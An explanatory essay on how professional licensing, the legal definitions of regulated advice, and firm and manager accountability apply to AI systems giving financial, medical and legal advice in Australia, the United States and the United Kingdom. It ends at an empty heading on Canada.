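# Licensing, competence standards and discipline for AI that gives professional advice

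## What a professional licence does

A professional licence is permission from the state, or from a body acting under its authority, to do work that the law forbids everyone else to do. Licence holders have normally passed some test of competence, must follow rules of conduct, and can lose the licence for breaking them. Medical licensing in the United States took shape in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced a chaotic market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies, according to Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). In 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld a state's power to require physicians to have a licence. The Flexner Report of 1910, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how widely the quality of training varied, and the reforms that followed gave the profession a common entry standard.

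Legislators wrote such rules with people in mind, but software now does some of the work. Automated services choose investment portfolios for members of the public, and a pilot scheme in Utah lets a company's software renew prescriptions on its own authority. People also ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini medical, legal and financial questions. Whether licensing can govern such advice depends on how much of a licence only makes sense for a human adviser, which is easier to judge one part at a time.

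### The parts of a licence

Professions and countries word their rules differently, but the same eight parts recur. Australian financial advice is a convenient example because its regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), has worked through what the rules mean for software. ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016) covers digital advice, or robo-advice, which is financial advice that algorithms produce without a human adviser's direct involvement.

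| Part | What it is for | Australian financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved activity | Keeps unqualified people out of work where mistakes do serious harm | A business that gives financial product advice needs a licence, or authorisation from a firm that has one |
| Entry test | Checks competence and character before the first client arrives | Firms show that they have the skills and resources; individual advisers generally need a degree, an exam pass and a year of work and training |
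| Conduct duties | Set out how the holder must treat clients | Act efficiently, honestly and fairly; manage conflicts of interest |
| Responsible person | Gives the regulator a named individual to hold answerable | A digital advice firm needs at least one manager who meets the standards for human advisers |
| Records | Let an outsider reconstruct the advice later | Firms maintain client records and protect the integrity of the data |
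| Supervision | Catches bad practice before clients complain | Firms oversee the people who act for them; ASIC carries out surveillance and investigations |
| Discipline | Stops or restrains a holder who has done wrong | A panel can suspend or cancel an individual adviser's registration |
| Redress | Makes good the client's loss | Firms must have a dispute resolution system and compensation arrangements |

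The parts of a licence depend on one another. Passing an exam is evidence of what someone knew that day, so a licence that lasts for decades also needs supervision, and supervisors need records. Discipline has force largely because only licence holders may advise, so an adviser who loses the licence must stop. Redress is possible without a licence, since an injured client can also sue an unlicensed adviser, but a licensing regime can require firms to hold insurance so that there is money to pay claims.

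### Licensing, registration and certification

Governments have weaker tools than licensing. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, distinguishes them from licensing by whether the law protects a job title, the work itself, or both. A licence protects both. Certification protects only the title, so anyone may do the work, but only people who have met the standard may call themselves certified. Registration requires practitioners to put their names on a list before they start, without having to prove any training. American accountancy was long a clear example of certification. Friedman (1962) wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* that in most states anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular test could put the letters CPA after their names.

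A certified practitioner who loses the certificate can keep working without the title, whereas a licensed one who loses the licence has to stop. For that reason, the National Governors Association reserves certification for work with less potential for harm. It cites four conditions for full licensing from Nebraska's rules: the potential harm must be serious enough to justify restricting entry; practitioners must work too independently for close supervision; the scope of practice (the tasks the licence permits) must be clear enough to distinguish from that of other professions; and those tasks must not be mostly ones that belong to the public at large.

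Official names don't reliably show whether a government is using registration, certification or licensing. A "certified nurse aide" cannot work in an American nursing home without the certificate, so it is in effect a licence. An American firm that calls itself a "registered investment adviser" must add a disclaimer that registration implies no particular level of skill or training (National Law Review, 2011). Australia also "registers" its financial advisers, but they must first meet education standards, and they commit a breach if they give personal advice while unregistered.

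### Licensing the firm and licensing the individual

A person or an organisation can hold a licence. An individual's licence certifies that person's training and character, while a firm's covers things that no individual has alone, such as capital, compliance systems, insurance and arrangements for handling complaints. Licensing in medicine and law developed around the individual practitioner. Financial regulators mainly license firms, but also check the people who work in them.

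ASIC licenses firms, and sometimes sole practitioners, to give financial product advice. Individuals must meet separate requirements to give retail clients personal advice, meaning a recommendation that takes account of one person's circumstances or appears to. Under the rules in ASIC's *Registration for relevant providers*, in force since February 2024, the firm must authorise the adviser, list them on a public register, then declare them fit and proper and register them separately. If an unregistered adviser gives personal advice, both adviser and firm are liable. In April, Parliament dropped its plan to make advisers register themselves every year from July 2026, according to Bright Law's *Financial advisers registration update*. Advisers must still complete at least 40 hours of continuing education a year, including nine on professionalism and ethics. These requirements for individuals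 do not apply directly to an algorithm. For digital advice, ASIC licenses the firm as usual and looks for a human adviser's qualifications in one of its managers.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) generally registers investment advisers that advise on more than $100 million of assets, while state authorities register most smaller ones, according to the SEC's *Investment Adviser Registration*. An exception relevant to software allows certain firms that advise exclusively through an interactive website to register with the SEC whatever their size. The states, not the SEC, license the individuals who work for SEC-registered firms. A client can therefore learn from a firm's SEC registration that it files disclosures and answers to a federal regulator, but can learn little about whether its advice is any good.

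In the United Kingdom, nobody may carry on a regulated activity by way of business without authorisation or an exemption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises the firms that advise the public, and its *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities* gives the maximum penalty for breaking the rule as two years' imprisonment and an unlimited fine. Individual advisers must also hold a statement of professional standing, which an accredited body renews each year after verifying their qualifications and obtaining a declaration that they have kept their knowledge up to date. A regulator must approve a firm's most senior managers, and under the Certification Regime the firm itself must certify that less senior staff in sensitive roles are fit and proper. Changes that the FCA (2026) announced in April cut the number of certification roles by about 15%, and the government has proposed taking the regime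 out of legislation so that regulators can design a lighter replacement.

### The economic case for licensing, and the case against

The usual economic argument for licensing starts from the fact that clients often cannot tell a good doctor or financial adviser from a bad one beforehand. They may not be able to tell afterwards either, since luck can make a sound investment plan lose money or a reckless one do well. In 1970 George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show that quality can fall when buyers cannot judge it.

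Suppose half the advisers in a town are careful, and their advice is worth $1,000 to a client and costs them $800 to give. The other half are careless, and their advice is worth $400 and costs $300. Clients who cannot tell the two apart will pay no more than the average value, $700. Careful advisers lose $100 on every client at that price, so they leave. Once clients realise that only careless advisers remain, the price falls to $400 or less. Each sale then creates $100 of value, instead of the $200 that careful advice would have created.

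Hayne Leland showed in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that this deterioration is a general feature of markets where sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard increases welfare in some cases. In the invented town, a rule that bars careless advisers brings the careful ones back. But the result depends on what careful advice costs to give. If it cost $950, the same rule would replace sales worth $100 with sales worth $50, and the town would be worse off. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed that the problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not help. He concluded that client ignorance cannot by itself justify licensing an occupation. Leland also cautioned that a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high.

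That last worry was already central to Friedman's attack on licensing. He argued that demands to license an occupation come from its members and hardly ever from customers they have cheated, because producers care intensely about their own trade while consumers spread their attention over thousands of purchases. Practitioners then run the system, he said, quoting the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that three quarters of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licence holders. His main example was medicine. During the 1930s Depression, the American Medical Association's education council wrote to medical schools saying that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had reduced its intake.

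Friedman thought certification would do nearly all the good claimed for licensing. He argued that the state can give clients the information they lack, and that clients who still prefer an uncertified adviser should be free to choose one. He allowed one serious exception, for harm to third parties, such as an epidemic caused by an incompetent physician. Defenders of licensing can answer that a certificate helps only clients who know to look for it, and that losing one does not stop a dangerous practitioner from practising. The complaint about self-interested boards applies less to ASIC, the SEC and the FCA, which are public regulators not run by the advisers they oversee, than to professions that police themselves.

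Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas tried to measure the costs and benefits of licensing by comparing workers in the same occupation across US states that do and do not license it. *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020), an account of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that licensing raised average wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduced employment in the occupation by 29%. The published study, *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023), found that clients valued licensed work more highly, but that this made up for only 80% of the rise in prices. Higher wages repaid workers for only 60% of the cost of the required training. Overall, licensing reduced the value that an occupation creates for its workers and customers together by about 12%, and workers bore 70% of the loss.

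These costs are substantial, but the method can detect them only in occupations that some states license and others don't. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so Kleiner and Soltas accept that their results reveal little about medicine or law. The findings may also apply poorly to software. Much of the measured cost is the time each new worker spends in training. A firm that puts an automated adviser through a test pays for the test once and can then serve any number of clients, so a demanding standard need not make advice scarce in the same way, though it could still keep small firms out. Scarcity is a real problem in financial advice. According to ASIC's guide, only around 20% of Australian adults seek personal advice, and the regulator backed digital advice partly as a cheaper option for the rest.

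### Three kinds of software

"AI advice" covers several arrangements that fit a licence very differently.

A rule-based digital adviser asks the client a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a limited list of recommendations. ASIC's guide describes a hypothetical start-up, Digital X, whose program asks about finances and goals, filters out people it does not suit, and assigns everyone else to one of a few portfolios of exchange-traded funds. The firm's staff can list in advance everything the program might recommend. The firm holds the licence and is responsible for the advice, even if it hired another company to write the algorithm. The developer needs no licence because it does not advise the clients.

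When a licensed professional uses an AI tool to give advice, the professional's existing licence covers that advice. A radiologist may use software that reads CT scans, for example, but the patient still has a doctor. Financial planners worked this way well before current AI. In Money Management's *RG255 should apply to all advice businesses* (2016), two lawyers responding to ASIC's new guide said that most Australian planners already relied on advice software from outside suppliers, and that the guide's expectations should apply to those planners too. The protection a licence gives in these cases depends on whether the professional really checks what the tool produces.

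A general-purpose assistant that the public consults directly has no fixed list of recommendations, and no professional stands between it and the user. A single model can interpret a laboratory result, suggest a dose and talk a patient through managing a disease. To Bressman, this looks more like a human practitioner than a medical device. The same assistant will also discuss a tenancy dispute or a pension, which makes it hard to meet Nebraska's condition that the scope of practice be clear and distinct.

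Which description fits depends on the deployer (the firm that offers the system to people) and on whether the person who acts on the model's answer gets it through someone with a licence. The underlying technology does not settle this, because a bank could build a narrow digital adviser on the same model that a solicitor uses for drafting and a member of the public consults at home.

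## When an answer from software counts as regulated advice

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between work that requires a licence from a regulator and work that does not. A firm needs a licence to offer a robo-adviser that picks a client's portfolio, but not to offer software that explains what a pension is. Much of what people ask a chatbot about money lies between these two cases. Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom word their definitions of advice differently, but none of the definitions depends on whether a human wrote the answer.

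### The three legal tests

In Australia, section 766B of the Corporations Act 2001 defines financial product advice as a recommendation or statement of opinion, or a report of either, that is intended to influence a person's decision about a particular financial product or class of products. It also covers a recommendation, opinion or report that "could reasonably be regarded as being intended" to have that influence. A court can therefore apply the definition to software without deciding whether a program can intend anything.

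Section 766B then divides financial product advice into personal and general advice. Advice is personal if the provider has considered one or more of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. The section expressly includes advice given electronically. All other financial product advice is general. Personal advice to retail clients carries much heavier duties, including a duty to act in the client's best interests.

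A disclaimer that advice is general does not always stop it from counting as personal advice, as the High Court of Australia showed in a 2021 case between Westpac and ASIC. Westpac staff had phoned members of its superannuation funds and encouraged them to move money from other funds into their Westpac accounts. The callers said at the start that the conversation would be general. The court still held that Westpac had given personal advice, because a reasonable member might have expected the bank to consider at least one of their objectives or some part of their financial situation.

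The American test, which is older, comes from section 202(a)(11) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. It defines an investment adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others, directly or through publications, on the value of securities or on whether to invest in, buy or sell them. The definition also covers anyone who issues analyses or reports on securities for compensation as part of a regular business. It excludes the publisher of a bona fide newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

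The Supreme Court interpreted the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion for publishers in *Lowe v SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after his criminal convictions, and then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The court ruled for Lowe because his newsletters gave every subscriber the same commentary and he had not timed them to particular market events. The exclusion protects such a publisher as long as the communications remain "entirely impersonal" and do not develop into the person-to-person relationships that advisers have with clients.

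In the United Kingdom, article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001 covers advice to an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Since 2018, most FCA-authorised firms have needed permission to advise only if they make a personal recommendation. That means recommending a transaction in a particular investment and either presenting it as suitable for the person or basing it on that person's circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

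The narrower test does not apply to an unauthorised company. Such a company can give regulated advice in Britain by commenting on the merits of one fund, even if it knows nothing about the person who asked. This is an odd result for AI, because a technology company with no licence faces a wider definition of advice than a bank does.

### Targeted support

The UK added a further category, targeted support, on 6 April 2026. It allows an authorised firm to make suggestions to groups of customers with common characteristics, and a firm needs a separate permission to offer it. The FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* gives the examples of suggesting a more sustainable withdrawal rate to someone running down a pension too fast, and suggesting that a customer with too much cash invest some of it in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. Targeted support is meant to reach people who get no advice.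 *The Mills Review* (2026), a study of AI and retail finance for the FCA's board, put the share of consumers who receive traditional regulated advice at about 9%.

Targeted support works differently from personal advice. According to the law firm CMS's *Targeted support*, a firm must define in advance the situations it will address, the segments of consumers who share each need, and a "ready-made suggestion" for each segment. When designing a suggestion, the firm judges whether it suits the segment and does not fully assess each individual. The rules prohibit segments so detailed that they resemble individual advice. A firm cannot use targeted support to recommend a particular annuity or to tell someone to consolidate pensions into a particular product, and it must label the service as targeted support. Customers can take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes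 between consumers and financial firms.

A firm must also withhold a suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the suggestion may be unsuitable for the customer. For example, if a customer volunteers that she has expensive debts, the firm may have to withhold a suggestion to invest her spare cash. A general-purpose assistant given the same detail will usually use it to give a more personal answer.

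### One question in three countries

Suppose a 58-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has £150,000 in a pension, owes £9,000 on credit cards and holds £20,000 in a share fund called Harbour Growth. She asks whether to sell the fund. The table applies the three definitions of advice to three possible replies. It leaves aside for now whether the company behind the chatbot is in the business of giving advice.

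| Reply | Australia | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual: "Harbour Growth charges 1.2% a year, and selling it may trigger capital gains tax" | Normally information, so no advice | Normally no advice, since it gives no view on value or on whether to sell | Normally information |
| Ranked options: "For someone in your position, clearing card debt comes first, then cash savings, then low-cost share funds" | Personal advice, because it covers a class of products and uses her circumstances | Probably advice, and too individual for the publisher's exclusion | Uncertain, because it names no particular investment |
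| Named product: "Sell Harbour Growth, clear the cards and put the rest in Northgate World Tracker" | Personal advice | Advice on buying and selling securities | Advice on investments, and a personal recommendation |

A factual reply can still count as advice under both the Australian and British tests if it is slanted. For example, a chatbot that lists only the fund's faults steers her towards selling. Her question makes such a reply more likely to be treated as advice, because she did not ask what the fund charges, and a reply that dwells on its charges invites her to draw a conclusion.

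The countries differ most on the ranked list. Australian law covers opinions about a class of products, so the reply doesn't have to name a fund to be covered. The SEC's staff have also long read the American definition to include advice on the merits of securities compared with other investments. For investment advice, British law requires a particular investment, and general remarks about share funds are not normally specific enough. But she asked about one fund that she owns, and a ranking that puts clearing debts above holding shares comes close to telling her to sell it. Advice on how to pay off her credit cards might also be debt counselling, which the UK regulates separately.

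When the answer names the product, it is advice under all three definitions. A human adviser who gave the same answer for payment, as a regular business, would need a licence in each country.

### The FCA's position on general-purpose assistants

The FCA nevertheless places general-purpose assistants outside its remit. It first raised the issue publicly in December 2025. In its March 2026 perimeter report, it considers that consumers who ask ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions are not receiving regulated advice. They therefore cannot use the Financial Ombudsman Service and have no protection from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when an authorised firm fails. But a model that a company deploys specifically to provide financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter". The FCA's only stated reason for this distinction is that general-purpose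 tools answer questions on many topics and "aren't set up" to help with financial advice or decisions.

In August, the lawyer Gareth Fatchett argued in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepted that there are legal complications. He described asking several widely available AI models for discrete financial advice.

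The wording of article 53 gives his objection some force. It covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, and contains no exception for companies whose products also have other uses. Where purpose matters in British law, there is a provision for it. Article 54 of the same order exempts advice in a newspaper, a periodical or a regularly updated news or information service if the principal purpose of the whole publication or service is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people to trade. That exemption would be largely unnecessary if a general purpose already kept a provider outside article 53. A provider could try to claim it, but a reply composed for one user, from details she has just typed in, does not look much like a periodical or a news service.

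The FCA's best legal argument probably rests on the requirement that a firm act by way of business. For investment advice, a Treasury order narrows that requirement: the company must carry on the business of engaging in advice or similar investment activities. Giving advice in the course of some other business is not enough. A model provider can say that its business is selling access to a general assistant, but this argument weakens as money questions become a larger and more deliberate part of the product. The provider's location may also matter, because the UK exempts some regulated activities that companies carry on from abroad, subject to conditions.

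American law similarly requires that the adviser be "in the business", but the SEC's staff have interpreted this broadly. In guidance from 1987 they took the view that advice need not be a company's main activity, and that anyone who gives specific investment advice is in the business unless they do so only in rare, isolated instances. That exception would not easily cover an assistant with millions of users. The compensation requirement is also easily met if users pay a subscription, but less clearly met by a free service. A provider would have to argue that its replies are closer to Lowe's newsletters than to an adviser's work, even though they are not impersonal in the way the newsletters were. It might do better to rely on the US Constitution's protection of free speech, the ground on which three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case.

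In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology. The proposal would have applied only to brokers and investment advisers, so it would not have covered a chatbot company unless the company already counted as a broker or adviser.

In Australia, the reasonable-person test makes it harder for a general assistant to stay outside the definition of personal advice, because someone who has just supplied her age, pension and debts would expect the reply to take them into account. Another provision of the Corporations Act treats a person who offers personal advice through a computer program as the provider of that advice, so the company behind the assistant cannot argue that nobody gave it. The remaining question is whether that company carries on a financial services business in Australia.

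Lawyers face a comparable boundary between legal information and legal advice, which American states police through bans on the unauthorised practice of law.

### What the providers' terms require

If a provider's purpose determines whether an answer counts as regulated advice, its own description of the product becomes important evidence. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Several news outlets took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. OpenAI's head of health AI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy restricted how people could use the service, but did not commit OpenAI to making ChatGPT refuse personal questions.

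Other companies' terms in force in late 2025 were similar. Google told users of its generative AI services not to rely on them for financial or other professional advice. Anthropic classed investment advice as a high-risk use and required businesses offering Claude's output to consumers to have a qualified professional review it and to disclose that AI was involved. This came close to requiring a licensed human, but it applied only when a business used Claude to serve clients, so a person who asked the Claude app about her own fund had no such reviewer.

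These terms support the providers' claim that they do not intend to act as advisers, but they are weak evidence of what the products do. If a company forbids reliance on its answers while its assistant produces a ranked list for a 58-year-old with card debts, the terms describe the legal position the company prefers. The Westpac case suggests that an Australian court, at least, would look beyond that description.

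### What consumers believe

Two surveys for the FCA in 2026 tested whether the public understands where the perimeter lies. In the larger one, the research company Yonder Consulting questioned 5,026 people online between 21 and 29 April. All held a bank or savings account, as 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder set quotas to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, region, housing tenure and ability to use the internet.

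Mills reported that 16% of people who carried out at least one personal finance task were using AI to help, rising to 20% among those who reviewed investments. Most of these users wanted AI to summarise, explain or compare information, but one in five had uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements, the sort of material that makes an answer personal. Of all respondents, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed.

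Yonder also asked people about a case in which someone takes investment advice from a general-purpose AI service and something goes wrong. Only 40% correctly answered that there would be no formal route to recourse. Many of the other 60% didn't know, so fewer than 60% wrongly believed there would be one.

In the second survey, on 24 July, the FCA questioned 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 56% trusted AI tools, against 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. The law firm Katten's *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors* adds that 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the basis of AI output alone, and that 32% mistakenly assumed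 that the ombudsman or the compensation scheme would cover them if the advice went wrong.

The most discussed figure is the 44% of respondents who mistakenly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. This result is ambiguous because authorised firms use AI too, so some of that information is regulated, and a respondent who had a bank's digital adviser in mind was not entirely wrong. Yonder's question named a general-purpose tool, so it is better evidence of confusion about chatbots. Both surveys show that many people do not know what protection they would have, but neither measured how often a chatbot's answer has cost anyone money.

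### Purpose or effect

A test based on the provider's purpose lets a company tell before launch whether it needs a licence, which matters when operating without one is a crime. Under a pure effects test, lawful software could become unlawful because a user typed in her debts. Providers would probably respond by blocking questions about money, which would hurt people who cannot afford an adviser. To meet their duties, licensed advisers also have to ask about a client's circumstances, and few people who type a quick question would sit through that.

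The purpose test is weak because it relies largely on evidence the provider writes. A company can build a product that gives personal recommendations, describe it as a general assistant and leave its users without redress. Mills reported complaints from regulated firms that they are not allowed to offer personalised support of a kind that unregulated AI platforms already provide. A bank with permission only for targeted support has to keep its customer segments broad, while a chatbot company with no permission can use everything the customer has uploaded.

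The effect on a user's decision is also a poor test by itself, because a newspaper column or a brother-in-law can persuade someone to sell a fund too. Australia's test, based on what a reasonable person would expect the provider to have considered, seems the better starting point. It gives more weight to how the service presents itself and what it asks users for than to the company's terms. If an assistant asked about a user's income and appetite for risk, connected to her bank account and earned a fee when she bought a fund, it would be difficult to call its advice incidental. An assistant that answered the same question by explaining how funds and card debt work, and then referred her to an adviser, would have a much better claim to stay outside regulation.

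Such a test has its own drawbacks. It depends on the facts of each product, products change every few months, and companies may not learn whether their product gives regulated advice until a court has ruled. ASIC's case against Westpac, which concerned telephone calls rather than software, took about four years to reach its final decision.

### The British debate in 2026

The FCA's March report listed general-purpose AI among issues outside its perimeter, but not among those where it wanted the perimeter changed. The FCA said its focus was on helping consumers understand what it does and does not regulate. On 30 April, its chief executive met the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister responsible for financial services, and they agreed to work together to understand how AI affects the perimeter (HM Treasury, 2026). That cooperation matters because the government and Parliament,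 not the FCA, decide what falls inside the perimeter.

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, published his review on 6 July. He found the activity-based regulatory perimeter broadly sound but under strain from general-purpose tools. On his scale of AI autonomy, the strain appears once software makes personalised recommendations, well before it acts on anyone's behalf. Mills recommended that the FCA consider a review of general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months. That review would examine how people use the models for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm could follow, and how the existing rules on advice, financial promotions and acting by way of business apply to conversations with them.

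Kirk, Toms and colleagues point out in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now. After the review, the FCA would choose between amending its guidance, recommending that the government make a change, and leaving things as they are. Mills wanted the FCA to seek stronger powers in the longer term, including direct powers under the Designated Activities Regime. That regime allows the Treasury to put a specific activity under FCA regulation without requiring every company that carries it out to obtain full authorisation. It could suit chatbots better than a choice between full authorisation and none. Parliament could, for instance, require providers to disclose paid placement of financial products without requiring them to assess each user's circumstances as an adviser would.

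By October the FCA had settled on a softer response. In a speech on 19 October, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, its chief data, information and intelligence officer called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice (Rusu, 2026). *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) quoted her request for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that the FCA was folding six of the seven Mills recommendations into existing work, was planning a framework for AI agents that act for customers, and had set no deadline for the disclaimers.

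Compliance with the request is voluntary because the FCA says the companies concerned are outside its remit. If people read them, disclaimers would address the misunderstanding found in the surveys, but they would not give anyone access to the ombudsman or make a bad recommendation less likely. Consumer law may help some users who lose money, though Mills noted the Law Commission's finding that the law's effectiveness depends on the context and that it may need reform.

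Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating new legislation on AI. The regulator presented this as the proportionate response despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). Mills had proposed a six-month perimeter review, ending on 6 January 2027, with the option of recommending a change to the government. Her answer, given before that period was over, makes such a recommendation look unlikely. The FCA could still amend its guidance without legislation, for example by explaining when a conversation becomes a personal recommendation and which features would bring a general assistant inside the perimeter.

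## Who answers for automated advice: licensed firms and responsible persons

When software gives regulated advice, the law needs to hold someone other than the software responsible. AI systems have no legal personality in Britain, so nobody can sue or prosecute one, as Mills notes, citing statements by the Law Commission. Regulators in Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada all place the main responsibility on the firm that offers the advice.

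A firm can pay compensation and lose its licence, but a fine paid with shareholders' money may not change what the people who act for the firm do. All four countries therefore also require firms to appoint named individuals to certain roles. The countries differ on whether such a person should know how to advise, run a compliance programme or manage a business.

### Australia: a qualified manager and someone who understands the algorithm

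ASIC's guide to digital advice, Regulatory Guide 255 (RG 255), dates from August 2016 and has changed little since. In June 2021 ASIC updated the guide's references to fee arrangements and adviser education, and in March 2022 it revised a sample question to reflect new rules on reporting breaches. The guide predates ChatGPT by six years, and its examples involve simple programs that choose from a short list of portfolios.

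RG 255 treats the law as technology neutral, so a firm has the same obligations whether it advises through people or software. But the training standards for advisers apply only to people, which leaves a gap when a program gives the advice.

ASIC closed this gap by relying on each licensed firm's duty to stay competent to provide the services its licence covers. A firm shows this competence through its responsible managers, who must together have the knowledge and skills to cover everything it offers. On this basis, ASIC requires one of them to meet the standards for a human adviser. Some managers had previously qualified through ten years' experience, so ASIC allowed a six-month transition.

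ASIC also expects at least one person in the business to have a general understanding of the technology. That person must understand "the rationale, risks and rules behind the algorithms" but need not be able to read the code. The firm also needs someone who can review the quality of the advice. One employee may do both jobs.

In its guide, ASIC requires a firm to have a qualified manager but only expects it to have a technical expert. ASIC uses "require" for legal obligations and "expect" for the usual ways of meeting them, so a firm that thinks it can comply without a technical expert may put its case to ASIC.

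Together, these people are supposed to supply the judgement of a human adviser. The manager can recognise that a portfolio is too risky for a client close to retirement, and the technical expert can find out why the program chose it. This works well for ASIC's hypothetical start-up Digital X, whose staff can look up the rule that matched the client to the portfolio. A large language model has no such rule. Someone can study the model's risks and explain why the firm chose it, but the only rules anyone can read are those the firm builds around it.

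Section 769B of the Corporations Act makes a firm responsible for advice from an algorithm it buys from a supplier. ASIC so expects the firm to choose the supplier carefully, monitor the supplier's work and have staff who understand the algorithm. If the tool is faulty, the firm may have a claim against the developer. Money Management's *Could digital advice tools place licensees at risk of class action?* reports that this would depend on the root cause of the breach and the terms of the contract.

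The licensee is liable to the client for bad advice. A responsible manager is not personally liable for every piece of bad advice just by holding that title, but ASIC can ban individuals who are incompetent or unfit, and a court can penalise a person involved in a breach. The Financial Accountability Regime is stricter on executives of banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, who must take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of financial services law. An independent start-up like Digital X falls outside that regime, so its managers can have a lighter personal duty than a bank executive in charge of a similar product.

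### United States: a compliance officer and perhaps no licensed adviser

An American investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in their interest with care and loyalty. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that the duty covers robo-advisers registered with the SEC. As in Australia, the firm owes the duty.

A rule the SEC adopted in 2003 requires every firm registered with it under the Investment Advisers Act to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent breaches of the Act, review them at least once a year, and designate a chief compliance officer to administer them. The SEC said this officer should know the Act and have enough authority to make colleagues follow the policies. It prescribed no exam, and the rule doesn't require any knowledge of software.

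A compliance officer is not automatically liable when the firm gives bad advice. SEC officials have said they usually bring charges only if the officer took part in the misconduct, misled the regulator or wholly failed to do the job. The SEC can also act against someone who fails reasonably to supervise "another person" who breaks the law. An algorithm is not a person under the Act, so the SEC would probably have to identify a human subordinate who broke the law, such as an employee who knowingly released a faulty program.

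The SEC created its exemption for small internet advisers in 2002 because a website can attract clients across the country within weeks, and its owner might otherwise have to register in dozens of states. The original exemption also let a firm advise up to 14 clients a year by other means. SEC examiners reported in 2021 that nearly half of the advisers they reviewed that relied on the exemption were not eligible for it.

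In March 2024 the SEC narrowed the exemption and gave firms until 31 March 2025 to comply. A firm must now keep an interactive website or app running at all times, apart from temporary outages, and use it to advise more than one client on an ongoing basis. Software must generate the advice from personal information that each client supplies. The SEC also ended the allowance for advising up to 14 clients by other means, so firms must now advise every client exclusively through the website or app.

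A firm cannot use the exemption if its staff write or modify the advice for particular clients. This is a sensible way to identify genuine internet businesses, but it gives a small firm that wants federal registration a reason to keep human advisers away from its clients. The firm may then have no individually licensed adviser, because states license adviser representatives, and under SEC rules an employee who does not regularly meet or communicate with clients generally isn't one. Firms large enough to register with the SEC without the exemption can combine software with human advisers.

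### United Kingdom: a senior manager and reasonable steps

Britain created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime because, after the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold particular executives responsible for failures when decisions had passed through so many committees. The regime has covered banks since 2016 and most other FCA-authorised firms since December 2019. Its basic conduct rules apply to nearly all employees, not only senior managers and certified staff.

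Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. The firm submits it with the application for approval and must update it when the responsibilities change significantly. If an advice algorithm goes wrong, the FCA can use these statements to find out who was in charge of it.

To hold a manager liable for a firm's breach under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must show that the firm committed the breach and that the manager was responsible for the activity in question at the time. It must also show that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. An earlier version of the law would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. The FCA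 can fine a manager it finds liable or ban them from the industry.

The test refers to the manager's position, so the chief executive of a ten-person firm does not have to do everything that a large bank's head of operations would. Senior managers must be fit and proper for their role, which includes being competent, but they do not have to pass an exam in AI.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, see no need for a separate senior manager function for AI. It expects attention to fall on the chief operations function. Only larger or more complex firms have to fill that post, so in a small digital advice firm responsibility for AI would usually lie with the chief executive or another director.

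Automation can remove a layer of control below the senior manager. A firm must certify a human adviser as fit and proper, but it has no one to certify when a program takes over the work. The FCA dealt with a similar problem in trading by requiring certification for people who approve a trading algorithm, or a material change to one, before it goes live. No certification role exists specifically for people who approve an algorithm that advises the public. Adding one would modestly extend an existing idea and put a second identifiable person between the software and the senior manager.

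### Canada: a registered adviser behind the website

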